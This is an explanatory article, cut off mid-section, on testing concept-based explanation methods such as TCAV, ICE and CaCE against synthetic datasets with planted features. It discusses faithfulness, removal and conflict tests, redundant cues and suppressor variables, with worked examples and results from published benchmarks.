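# Testing concept-based explanations on datasets where the deciding feature is known

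## What is a concept-based explanation, and why test it against a known answer?

A concept-based explanation describes a classifier's behaviour in terms of properties that a person can name and show examples of, such as "striped" or "contains a dog". The classifier is usually a neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a score for each of several classes. Its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular score just by looking at them. Researchers have therefore built methods that translate what happens inside the network into concepts, so that a user can learn, for example, that stripes raise the score for "zebra".

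Such a method is hard to check because, for an ordinary classifier, nobody knows the correct explanation. The claim about stripes sounds right but may be wrong, since a network could recognise zebras by the grassland behind them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations. It notes that the lack of a known answer complicates evaluation, because establishing one would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which the explanation was meant to supply.

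Inspecting a few examples by eye doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an explanation of a boat classifier points to the water and ignores the boat. The method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the network relies on the water. If the explanation points to the hull instead, both network and method may be sound, or the network may use the water and a faulty method may have pointed to the hull by chance. Dembinsky and colleagues count four such combinations, and a person who judges by whether the explanation looks sensible reaches the right conclusion in only one of them.

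Researchers can instead build a dataset where they choose the property that decides the label, train a classifier on it, and check whether the explanation method identifies that property. What this test can detect depends on what the method computes.

### How TCAV works

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which much of the later work builds on. TCAV operates on a layer of a trained network. A network processes an image in stages, called layers, and each layer turns the numbers from the previous one into a new list of numbers. The list a layer produces for an image is the layer's activations. If the list has $m$ entries, the image becomes a point in an $m$-dimensional space. We write $a(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at the chosen layer, and $g_k$ for the rest of the network,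 which turns activations into the raw score for class $k$, before any conversion to a probability. The network's score for class $k$ is then $g_k(a(x))$.

The user first gathers images that show the concept, say photographs of striped things, and a second set of random images. The concept images need not come from the network's training data, and there need not be many: Kim and colleagues managed with 30 pictures per concept from a search engine in one of their experiments. The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two clouds of points. Such a classifier computes $w \cdot a + b$ and outputs "concept" when the result is positive. Its boundary is the flat surface where $w \cdot a + b = 0$, and the vector $w$ stands at right angles to that surface, pointing to the concept side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept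 activation vector (CAV):

$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The next step is to find out whether movement in this direction changes the class score. For an image $x$ of class $k$, the sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(a(x) + \varepsilon v) - g_k(a(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla g_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla g_k$ lists how fast the class score rises with each activation, and the dot product with $v$ picks out the part of that rise that lies along the concept direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. With $X_k$ for the set of images of class $k$,

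$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

In a toy case with only two activations, let the gradient of the zebra score for one zebra image be $(2, -1)$ and the CAV for "striped" be $(0.6, 0.8)$. The sensitivity is $2 \times 0.6 + (-1) \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so a small step of size $\varepsilon$ toward "striped" raises the zebra score by about $0.4\varepsilon$, and the image counts as positive. Another zebra image with gradient $(1, -2)$ has a sensitivity of $-1$ and counts as negative. If 83 of 100 zebra images are positive, the TCAV score is 0.83. The score ignores the sizes of the sensitivities, a weakness that Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) set out to fix in *α-TCAV*.

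A score near 1 means that the concept pushes the network toward the class, a score near 0 means that it pushes the network away, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. According to Schnoor and colleagues, the accuracy of the linear classifier indicates whether the layer encodes the concept, while the sensitivities bear on whether the network uses it for the prediction. For example, a layer can encode the colour of the sky very well even if the network doesn't use it.

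Any two sets of images yield a CAV, including two sets of random images, so a single score proves little. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against a fresh batch of random images each time, and run a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores. With $R$ runs, mean score $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{R}}$$

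The reference value is 0.5 because moving along a direction unrelated to the class is as likely to raise the class score as to lower it. This holds only on average. If the images of a class have similar gradients, a random direction will score close to 0 or close to 1 in any one run, and only the mean over many runs will be near 0.5. Kim and colleagues also halve the significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for testing more than one hypothesis. In one layer of a standard image network, the test rejected the irrelevant concept "dotted" for zebras even though it had a high score.

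*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant that measures the reference value instead of assuming it. The user also fits CAVs that separate one random set from another, computes their TCAV scores, and compares these with the concept's scores using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. A concept passes if $p < 0.01$. The mean score for the random CAVs is often very close to 0.5 anyway.

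Significance in this sense is a fairly low bar. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean score of 0.52 gives $t \approx 4.5$, though hardly anyone would call that a strong effect. The runs also share the same concept images and differ only in the random ones, so the test misses any variation that comes from the choice of concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied the variation that comes from the random images. They showed that the variance of a CAV shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, and they warn that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They also cite earlier work in which different collections of images for the same concept gave CAVs that pointed in quite different directions.

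TCAV grew out of dissatisfaction with saliency maps, which mark the input pixels that an attribution method rates as important. A gradient-based saliency map uses the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, while TCAV uses the derivative along a concept direction inside the network. Each saliency map describes a single image. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures whose maps highlight the ears to different degrees, which doesn't show how much ears matter to the class "cat". A map also doesn't show which property of the highlighted area matters. A bright patch on a zebra's flank is equally consistent with stripes, black-and-white colouring and the outline of the body. A TCAV score is one number for a whole class and one concept that the user chose. But the user has to think of the concept beforehand and find examples of it, and the score doesn't give a location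 in the image.

### Discovered concepts and concept bottlenecks

A second family of methods doesn't need the user to supply the concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an early procedure that cuts images into patches of similar pixels, sorts the patches into clusters, and computes a TCAV score for each cluster. Other methods work on the activations directly. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) works through one of these, ICE, in detail. ICE collects the activations of many images of one class into a table of nonnegative numbers. It then approximates the table with a small set of directions and, for each location in each image, an amount of each direction. A person looks at the images with the largest amounts of a direction and names it if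 they can. ICE also multiplies the average amount of each direction in an image by a weight to get that direction's contribution to the class score. These contributions explain a reconstructed network, in which the approximate activations have replaced the real ones. Kůr and colleagues prove that the typical gap between the two networks' outputs is at most the reconstruction error times a constant for how steeply the output reacts to the activations. If the reconstruction is poor, the explanation may be clear but not fit the original network.

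Concept bottleneck models build the concepts into the classifier from the start. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) traces the design to Koh and colleagues, who published it in 2020. The model first predicts a score between 0 and 1 for each of a fixed list of concepts, then computes the class from those scores alone:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; (c_1(x), \dots, c_n(x)) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{class}$$

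A bird classifier of this kind might first estimate "red wing" and "hooked beak" and then use those scores to name the species. If the model gets "red wing" wrong, a user can correct that score and see whether the predicted species changes. However, somebody has to label every concept for the training images, and *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the cost of expert labels as a reason why researchers turned to discovery methods. Kůr and colleagues point to variants that loosen the bottleneck by passing a whole vector per concept to the final stage. Such a vector can carry predictive information beyond whether the concept is present.

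### Faithfulness and plausibility

People who judge any of these explanations by eye are measuring plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. In one of the paper's examples, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no reason to suspect it.

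They argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation wouldn't need one. Measuring whether explanations help people at a task doesn't test faithfulness either, which they show with an imaginary system. It highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon do better at the task, because the nicer-looking explanations come with the correct outputs, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. They apply the same standard to models described as interpretable by design, which would include concept bottleneck models, and say that this description also needs checking.

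No method measures faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes this point for language models, where researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and the verdict can change with the task and the model. A dataset with a known answer is one such proxy, and what it measures depends on where the answer comes from. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 papers that compare explanations with an answer attached to the dataset. In 69 of them, the answer came from human annotations, such as an outline drawn around the relevant object. Agreement with an outline mostly measures plausibility, because a network may use a different region from the one an annotator would use, and a faithful explanation of that network will then score poorly. The other 50 used synthetic data, where the answer follows from how the data was generated,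 and only this kind of answer can provide evidence about faithfulness.

A *discriminative feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in a dataset. A *planted feature* is a discriminative feature that the dataset's makers added on purpose. *Reliance* is how much the classifier's output changes when a feature is changed. It is a property of the trained classifier, so a feature can be discriminative in the dataset without the classifier relying on it. A *false positive* is an explanation that marks a feature as important when the classifier does not rely on it.

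Yeh and colleagues describe how TCAV could produce a false positive for a classifier that depends only on whether an animal is black or white, if 90% of the cats in the dataset are white and 90% of the dogs are black. Because "cat" and "white" often occur together, their CAVs may point in nearly the same direction, and "cat" may get a high score even though species doesn't affect the output. On a real dataset nobody would notice, since an animal classifier that uses the concept "cat" looks reasonable.

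### The basic test

With a planted feature, the test takes three steps:

1. Choose a property and build a dataset in which it predicts the label.
2. Train a classifier on that dataset.
3. Apply the explanation method to the trained classifier and see whether it names the planted feature.

Kim and colleagues ran an early version of this test on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written into each picture. In the cleanest dataset, every photograph of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. In the others, they replaced the correct caption with a random word, such as "rabbit", with probability $p$, so at $p = 0.3$ about three captions in ten were random. They trained four networks, each on data with a different $p$. For the third step, they built a CAV for the pictured object from each class's photographs, and a CAV for the caption from images in which they kept the caption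 and shuffled all the other pixels. A faithful method should give the higher score to whichever of the two the network relied on. Because a network can get the label from the object, the caption or both, they also had to establish separately which it used.

Another design keeps the pictures fixed and changes the labels. Yeh and colleagues describe BAM, a dataset of objects pasted into scenes, on which researchers train one network to name the object and another to name the scene. An object concept such as "dog" should score higher in the object network, and a scene concept should score higher in the scene network. This comparison relies less on the absolute value of the score, which is useful when nobody knows how high a score should be.

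The test needs a feature that the classifier ignores as well as one that it uses, because a method that rated every concept as important would always identify the planted feature. The caption dataset can supply an ignored feature at $p = 1$, where every caption is a random word and carries no information about the class. If a network trained on those pictures ignores the captions but a method still ranks them above the object, that ranking is a false positive.

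## How do researchers know that the classifier uses the planted feature?

The makers of a dataset choose which features predict the label, but not which of those features the trained network relies on. For example, they may want a network to tell squares from circles by the whole shape, but a network that detects only corners will also classify every image correctly, because every square has corners and no circle does. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to illustrate the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many models can reach the same accuracy from different information.

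They also produced a real case by training a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the edge, and the other had a round object in each of those places. They then split each image into a version with only the central object and a version with only the edge object. The network classified both edge-only versions correctly but only one of the two centre-only versions, which is no better than guessing. Any real test would use far more than two training images, but the case shows that a network can reach 100% accuracy without needing everything its makers planted.

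### The blame problem

If an explanation method highlights only the edge object in this network's images, but the answer key lists both objects, the method loses points even though it is right about what the network uses. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) names this difficulty in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*: when an explanation scores badly, we may not know whether to blame the explanation or the model. Conversely, a method that always highlights the central object would gain points for a feature that the network doesn't need.

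One of his examples is a synthetic dataset of clustered points, whose makers list the features that are supposed to matter for each cluster. For one cluster they omit the horizontal coordinate, yet the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates that cluster from its neighbours by that coordinate. A faithful explanation would receive a lower score for including it.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth". The ground truth of the data is the set of features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data. The ground truth of the model is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model has picked up a spurious correlation. Faithfulness concerns the model, so testing it requires the ground truth of the model.

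Many tests still use the ground truth of the data. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) takes its answer table from the rules that generated the data, so the table would be the same for any model trained on them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a dataset that places six kinds of geometric shape on busy backgrounds. All six classes draw on the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background can't predict the class and the network is unlikely to rely on it. The paper reasonably assumes that the network uses the shape, but the network could still use only the corners of a square, while the answer key marks the whole figure.

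### Removing a feature

The most direct check is to remove the planted feature from test images and measure the trained network's accuracy. If accuracy falls to chance, the network needed the feature; if it stays the same, the network can do without the feature, though it may still use it when present. Zhang and colleagues, whose split images amount to a removal test, conclude that the network ignored the central object completely. The test shows only that the central object wasn't enough to determine the class, and the object may still have had a small effect on the scores.

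Accuracy may also fall because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. For example, covering a bird's head with a grey rectangle hides the head but also adds a new shape to the image. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this can affect the evaluation of explanations, using networks whose correct explanations they knew. They ranked several attribution methods by agreement with the correct explanation, and then by each of three common scores, which are computed by inserting or removing pixels and recording how the output changes. They did this for a network that ignores unfamiliar colours and for one that reacts to them unpredictably. The table gives the rank correlation between each score's ranking and the correct one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

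| Score | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The insertion score was not very good for ranking methods, and it became useless for that once the network reacted to colours that were absent from its training data.

A researcher can avoid unfamiliar images by also removing the feature from the training set and retraining. But Akhavan Rahnama points out that the blame problem then returns, because retraining produces a different network that may not represent the one being explained. High accuracy after retraining shows that other features in the data predict the label, but it is weak evidence that the original network used them.

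It is better to include images with missing features in the training set from the start, because this makes the removal test much easier to interpret. However, it also changes what the network learns. A network trained on many images of birds without beaks may rely less on beaks than an ordinary network would, so the results apply to networks trained in this way.

### Putting two cues in conflict

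A removal test deals with one feature at a time. When two features both predict the label, a researcher can build images in which they indicate different classes and check which feature the network's prediction matches. Nothing is missing from these images, so they may look more natural than images with a hole in them. They can still be unlike the training images if the two features always agreed during training, as object and caption did in the cleanest of Kim and colleagues' datasets.

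The result also needs careful interpretation. Suppose a network sorts pictures into classes A and B. In the training images, a symbol in the corner matches the label 100% of the time and the background colour matches it 90% of the time. On new images where the symbol and background indicate different classes, the network's prediction matches the symbol 70% of the time and the background 30% of the time.

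The training set already contains conflicts here, because in the 10% of images with the wrong background the symbol is still right. Suppose the network handles these as it handles the new conflict images and gets all the other images right. Its accuracy is then

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.97$$

The background alone would give 90% accuracy, so a researcher who saw only the 97% might well write "symbol" in the answer key. That would be wrong for the 30% of conflict images where the background decides the class, and "background" would be wrong for the other 70%. These percentages count outcomes across images and don't measure how much either cue moves the score, so they don't mean that each image's score is 70% due to the symbol and 30% due to the background.

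For example, suppose the network adds up evidence, and a positive score means A while a negative score means B. The background always moves the score by 2 in its direction, a clear symbol moves it by 3, and a faint symbol moves it by 1. If 70% of the conflict images have a clear symbol, the network behaves as described. The table shows the effect of reversing either the symbol or the background when the symbol points to A and the background points to B.

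| Conflict image | Original score | Background changed | Symbol changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear symbol (70%) | 3 − 2 = +1, class A | +5, class A | −5, class B |
| Faint symbol (30%) | 1 − 2 = −1, class B | +3, class A | −3, class B |

In every image, changing the background moves the class score by 4, and changing the symbol moves it by 6 or 2. A correct answer key would list both cues with these amounts. An accurate TCAV test should give both concepts a score of 1, because a small step towards either one raises the class score in every image. Anyone who expected TCAV scores of 0.7 for the symbol and 0.3 for the background would wrongly conclude that TCAV had failed.

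A different network could produce the same 70% by using only the symbol when the symbol is clear and only the background when the symbol is faint. It would assign the same class to every image as the first network, so accuracy and conflict tests can't distinguish the two. But in images with a clear symbol, the background would have no effect on the second network's score. To detect this difference, a researcher has to change one cue at a time and record the score. The researcher also has to specify whether the answer key describes the score or the predicted class.

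### Changing one property of the same scene

Computer-generated images make such changes easy, because the researcher can render a scene again with one property altered and everything else the same. FunnyBirds, a dataset from 2023 on which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build, consists of artificial birds with a beak, eyes, feet, tail, wings and body. Each part comes in several shapes and colours, and the combination determines which of 50 classes a bird belongs to. To remove a part, the program draws the background that the part was hiding. The importance of part $S_j$ in image $x$ is then

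$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $f$ is the network's score for the class and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same picture without the part. If the score is 8 with the beak and 5 without it, the beak has an importance of 3. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so these pictures aren't strange to the network.

An answer key of this kind comes from the model, so it remains valid even when the model performs poorly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to silhouettes, tables of numbers and time series. Their time-series classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.63. They could still use it to test explanations, because an explanation is meant to identify what moved the classifier's output, whether or not that output was correct.

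However, the answer key depends on how the researchers change the input, and their results on tabular data show how much this matters. They lowered one feature at a time by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in the output. Of six methods, the plain gradient matched the answer key most closely, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, because with steps this small the two calculate nearly the same thing. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compare each input with a reference point, here zero, scored about 0.64. They may have done worse mainly because they measure something different about the same network. On the silhouettes, where the researchers removed whole parts, no method scored above 0.38.

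### Building the answer into the network

Researchers can also use a model simple enough to read. In logistic regression, the log-odds of a class are a sum of terms $w_m x_m$, each a learned weight times a feature value. Akhavan Rahnama describes work that treats these terms as the correct explanation of each prediction, so an explanation that disagrees with them is counted as wrong. He finds that only this kind of evaluation avoids doubt about whether the explanation or the model is at fault. But people want explanations for models that they can't read, and a method that works on logistic regression may not work on a deep network.

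AttributionLab gets closer to a deep network by setting the weights of one by hand. The images contain patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network has to say which patch colour covers the most pixels. Its parts use the standard operation $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(u, 0)$. For whole numbers, the expression

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

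equals 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ gives a detector $I_N$ that responds only to the number $N$. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers $(r, g, b)$ for red, green and blue, so a detector for the colour $(R, G, B)$ is

$$C(r, g, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

which equals 1 only when all three numbers match. Later layers add up the matching pixels for each colour. Every patch pixel therefore counts equally, either for its own colour or against the others, and background pixels count for nothing.

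Zhang and colleagues found that the result can depend on a setting that users rarely think about, the reference image that integrated gradients uses to represent "nothing there". Many users choose black, but the background in AttributionLab was a very dark grey, with the value 20 in each colour channel. The method failed the test with a black reference and passed with the true background colour. Nobody knows the right reference for an ordinary photograph, so a user couldn't make this correction there.

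Researchers usually claim that an attribution method works for a whole class of models $\mathcal{F}$. If $M(f)$ measures how faithful the method's explanations of model $f$ are, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable value, the claim is that $M(f) \geq \gamma$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. A single model with $M(f) < \gamma$ refutes this claim, but no number of successes on individual models proves it. The hand-built network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable to a small trained network, but a trained network wouldn't normally arrange its calculations so neatly. A method that fails on the hand-built network has a fault, at least with those settings, but a method that passes could still fail on a network that mixes many features in the same activations.

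*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, describes a test called DiFull, which uses an ordinary trained network with some of its connections cut. The researchers put four photographs into a two-by-two grid and passed each one through the network separately, with its own final classification stage, so the score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three. In the bottom-right corner they put another picture of the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

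Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds its map from the activations of a late layer, marked both pictures. It averages gradients over the whole grid before combining them with the activations, so it can't distinguish the picture that influenced the score from the one that couldn't. This is certainly an error, and a rare case where the network can't be the cause. Gradient-based methods did almost perfectly, but only because the gradient with respect to a disconnected picture is zero. Their success is therefore little evidence of how well they explain the connected picture. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't be used to judge which parts of that picture matter, because the correct answer within it is unknown.

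### Redundant cues

So far, removing a feature that the network uses has changed the output. That needn't happen when two cues are redundant, meaning that either one is enough. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ equal 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose the network computes

$$f = \max(c_1, c_2)$$

The output is 1 when both cues are present. It is still 1 if we remove only one cue, so the formula for $g_j$ gives each cue an importance of zero. But removing both lowers the output to 0. An answer key based on single removals would therefore wrongly list both cues as unused.

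The opposite check is to keep one part and remove everything else. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, call an explanation sufficient if the selected part alone ensures the predicted label. Here each cue alone is sufficient, so a fair answer key would accept either. They also show that whether sufficient explanations exist depends on both the classifier and the parts the explainer may select. For example, if a classifier checks whether two symbols match, no single symbol can be sufficient, so even a good explainer will fail if it may select only one.

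Redundant evidence is common in photographs. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares two kinds of map on scenes such as a basket of strawberries. A map of local sensitivity highlights all the strawberries, because changing any of them affects the output a little. A method that searches for the smallest sufficient set of pixels highlights one or a few. Both maps can be faithful, but the second would score lower against an answer key that outlines every strawberry.

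In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) propose a score, MSI, that they also use as a sign of whether an image has one dominant solution or several. MSI compares how well the model predicts from the highlighted region with how well it predicts from the rest of the image. It also accounts for how accuracy changes as pixels inside the region are added or removed, and subtracts the share of the image that the region covers. If the region and the rest are each enough for a correct prediction, the comparison is near zero.

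Researchers trained an explanation method called LAX and applied it to three datasets. Each image in Synthetic MNIST shows one handwritten digit on a noisy background. CUB-200 contains photographs of birds, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. Many of the CIFAR-10 photographs have several regions that are each enough to classify the image.

| Dataset | Prediction part of the score | Share of image highlighted | MSI |
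|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic MNIST | 0.787 | 0.205 | 0.582 |
| CUB-200 | 0.445 | 0.265 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.345 | 0.337 | 0.007 |

The order fits their account, but the score is a weak measure of redundancy. Their supplement describes the MNIST scores as close to 1, but the measured average is 0.582. A value near 0 can also mean that the highlighted region is too large, as they acknowledge. The score also depends heavily on the explanation method. Grad-CAM, for example, gets 0.091 on the same MNIST network. For a single image, it's more informative to check whether the model gives the right answer from the highlighted region alone and again from everything else. They show several CIFAR-10 images where it does. In a test with planted features, the test's designers can run the same check on each feature in turn.

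### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable helps a prediction even though it is unrelated to the label. For example, if you weigh a cat by holding it while you stand on a scale, your own weight is unrelated to the cat's, but you have to subtract it from the reading.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reduces the idea to two features. The label depends on a signal $z$. The first feature is the signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the disturbance alone, $x_2 = \eta$. If $z$ and $\eta$ are independent, $x_2$ has no relation to the label. Yet the best model computes

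$$x_1 - x_2 = (z + \eta) - \eta = z$$

and so gives $x_2$ a weight as large as that of $x_1$, with the opposite sign. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) offers an example from images. Part of the background may reveal the general lighting, which a network can use to correct the brightness of the object in front of it.

The two notions of ground truth give opposite answers about $x_2$. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the label. By that standard $x_2$ is unimportant, and the paper found that many popular methods do badly because they highlight such features. But the model relies on $x_2$, since changing it changes the output. An explanation that highlights $x_2$ is therefore faithful to the model, and the "false positives" in this literature are errors about the data but not necessarily about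 the model.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) considers a model that gives high importance to a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity. A reader may conclude that the model bases its decisions on the attribute, when it may only be using the attribute to remove related variation from other features. Features used this way are called suppressors, and a doctor looking for the causes of a disease would also want to leave them out.

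For a linear model, one remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which records how they vary together. In the example the weights are $(1, -1)$, and

$$\begin{pmatrix} \sigma_z^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 & \sigma_\eta^2 \\ \sigma_\eta^2 & \sigma_\eta^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_z^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\sigma_z^2$ and $\sigma_\eta^2$ are the variances of the signal and the disturbance. The suppressor's importance becomes zero. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this kind of correction to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal, and report fewer such attributions on the XAI-TRIS benchmark. The correction suits a user who wants to learn about the data. For a user who wants to know what the model responds to,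 it removes a correct part of the answer.

When every class has the same distribution of backgrounds, the background can't predict the label, but the network may still use it as a suppressor, to correct for lighting or contrast. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change the background behind a fixed shape and check that the score stays the same.

TCAV has its own version of the problem, because a CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier. Suppose a concept raises only the first of two activations and both activations share the same disturbance. The fitted CAV will then point roughly along $(1, -1)$. If the class score depends only on the second activation and falls as it rises, the gradient is $(0, -1)$, and the sensitivity is

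$$(0, -1) \cdot \frac{(1, -1)}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

The derivative of the class score along the concept vector is positive for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, even though adding the concept to an image wouldn't change the class score. The TCAV score is a false positive about the model as well as the data. A researcher would catch it only by changing the concept in the images and seeing that the output stays the same.

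## What did concept methods score on simple datasets?

### Captions on photographs

Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of their four networks on photographs without captions to find out whether each network classified the captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers by the object or by the caption. They took a network to be using the object if its accuracy stayed high, and the caption if its accuracy fell.

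They rightly call this answer "approximated", because it comes from testing the networks on pictures with the captions removed. A network that can use either the image or the caption would also do well on that test, and the network trained at $p = 0$ had never seen a picture without a caption.

For cabs, the networks did well without captions at every noise level, and the TCAV score was higher for the object than for the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the object. The cucumber result is more convincing, because a method that always favoured objects would also have given the right result for cabs. The comparison covers only four networks and two classes, and Kim and colleagues judged the agreement from charts without calculating a measure of it.

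They also tested whether people could get the same answer from saliency maps. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw maps for either the network with perfect captions or the one with purely random captions. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their maps and rated the importance of the object and of the caption on ten-point scales. Workers identified the more important cue 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of map never both pointed to the right cue. Workers were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

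In the original study, people couldn't tell from two kinds of saliency map which cue a network relied on, while the TCAV scores, as the researchers read them, agreed with the approximated answer. The paper reports no group of participants who saw TCAV scores, so it doesn't show that people did better with TCAV. In 2022, however, Yeh and colleagues wrote that people who saw TCAV scores could almost always tell which network relied on which cue. Been Kim is an author of both texts, so that statement may rest on unpublished data.

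A comparison of that kind would also have favoured TCAV. It gives participants two numbers already labelled "object" and "caption", so they only have to pick the larger. With a saliency map, they have to estimate by eye how much brightness falls on each. A fairer comparison would show participants the total saliency inside and outside the caption area.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used objects instead of captions and a formula instead of human judges. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 images. Each shows an object from one of ten classes, such as a dog or a backpack, pasted at a random place into one of ten kinds of scene, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. Each pairing of object and scene has 1,000 images, so knowing the object doesn't help predict the scene, or vice versa.

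Yang and Kim checked what their object network and scene network relied on. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, while the scene network's didn't fall. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network was reduced to guessing and the object network was unaffected. The results of the removal test are much clearer here than they were for captions, because each network relied on only one of the two cues.

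They score each method by comparing the same concept across the two networks, because a method that rated everything as unimportant would never overrate the dog in the scene network, and two methods may use different scales. If $G_c(f)$ is the importance that a method gives to concept $c$ in network $f$, the model contrast score is

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_1) - G_c(f_2)$$

where $f_1$ is the network that should rely more on the concept. For TCAV, $G_c$ is the TCAV score. For a saliency map, it is the average brightness over the object's pixels in correctly classified images. A method that gives "dog" 0.9 in the object network and 0.8 in the scene network has a contrast of 0.1. A method that gives 0.4 and 0.1 has a contrast of 0.3 and ranks higher, although it calls the dog less important in both.

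TCAV had the highest contrast of all the methods tested, closely followed by Grad-CAM. Yang and Kim also trained ten more scene networks, varying the number of scene classes with a dog in every image from one to all ten. A dog is an excellent clue to bamboo forests when it appears only there, but it becomes less useful as more classes include it, and useless when all ten do. They measured how much accuracy on bamboo forests fell when they removed the dog, and TCAV's contrast followed that fall more closely than any other method's. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that tends to outline whatever is in the picture, hardly changed across the ten networks.

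TCAV ranked first on the only one of the benchmark's three measures that applies to it. The other two count false positives within a single network by comparing the saliency of an image region with and without a dog in it, and TCAV gives only one number per class. Its ranking shows that its scores differ between networks in the right direction, but it could still give a misleading score to a concept that a network doesn't use.

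### Bars whose colour doesn't matter

Another dataset, BARS, tests exactly that. Each image contains one bar, which is horizontal or vertical and red or green. The orientation is the class, and the colour is a concept that the network may or may not use. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, used it because they could recolour a bar and leave everything else in the image unchanged. Their causal concept effect is the average change in the network's output when they do so:

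$$\mathrm{CaCE} = E[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - E[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

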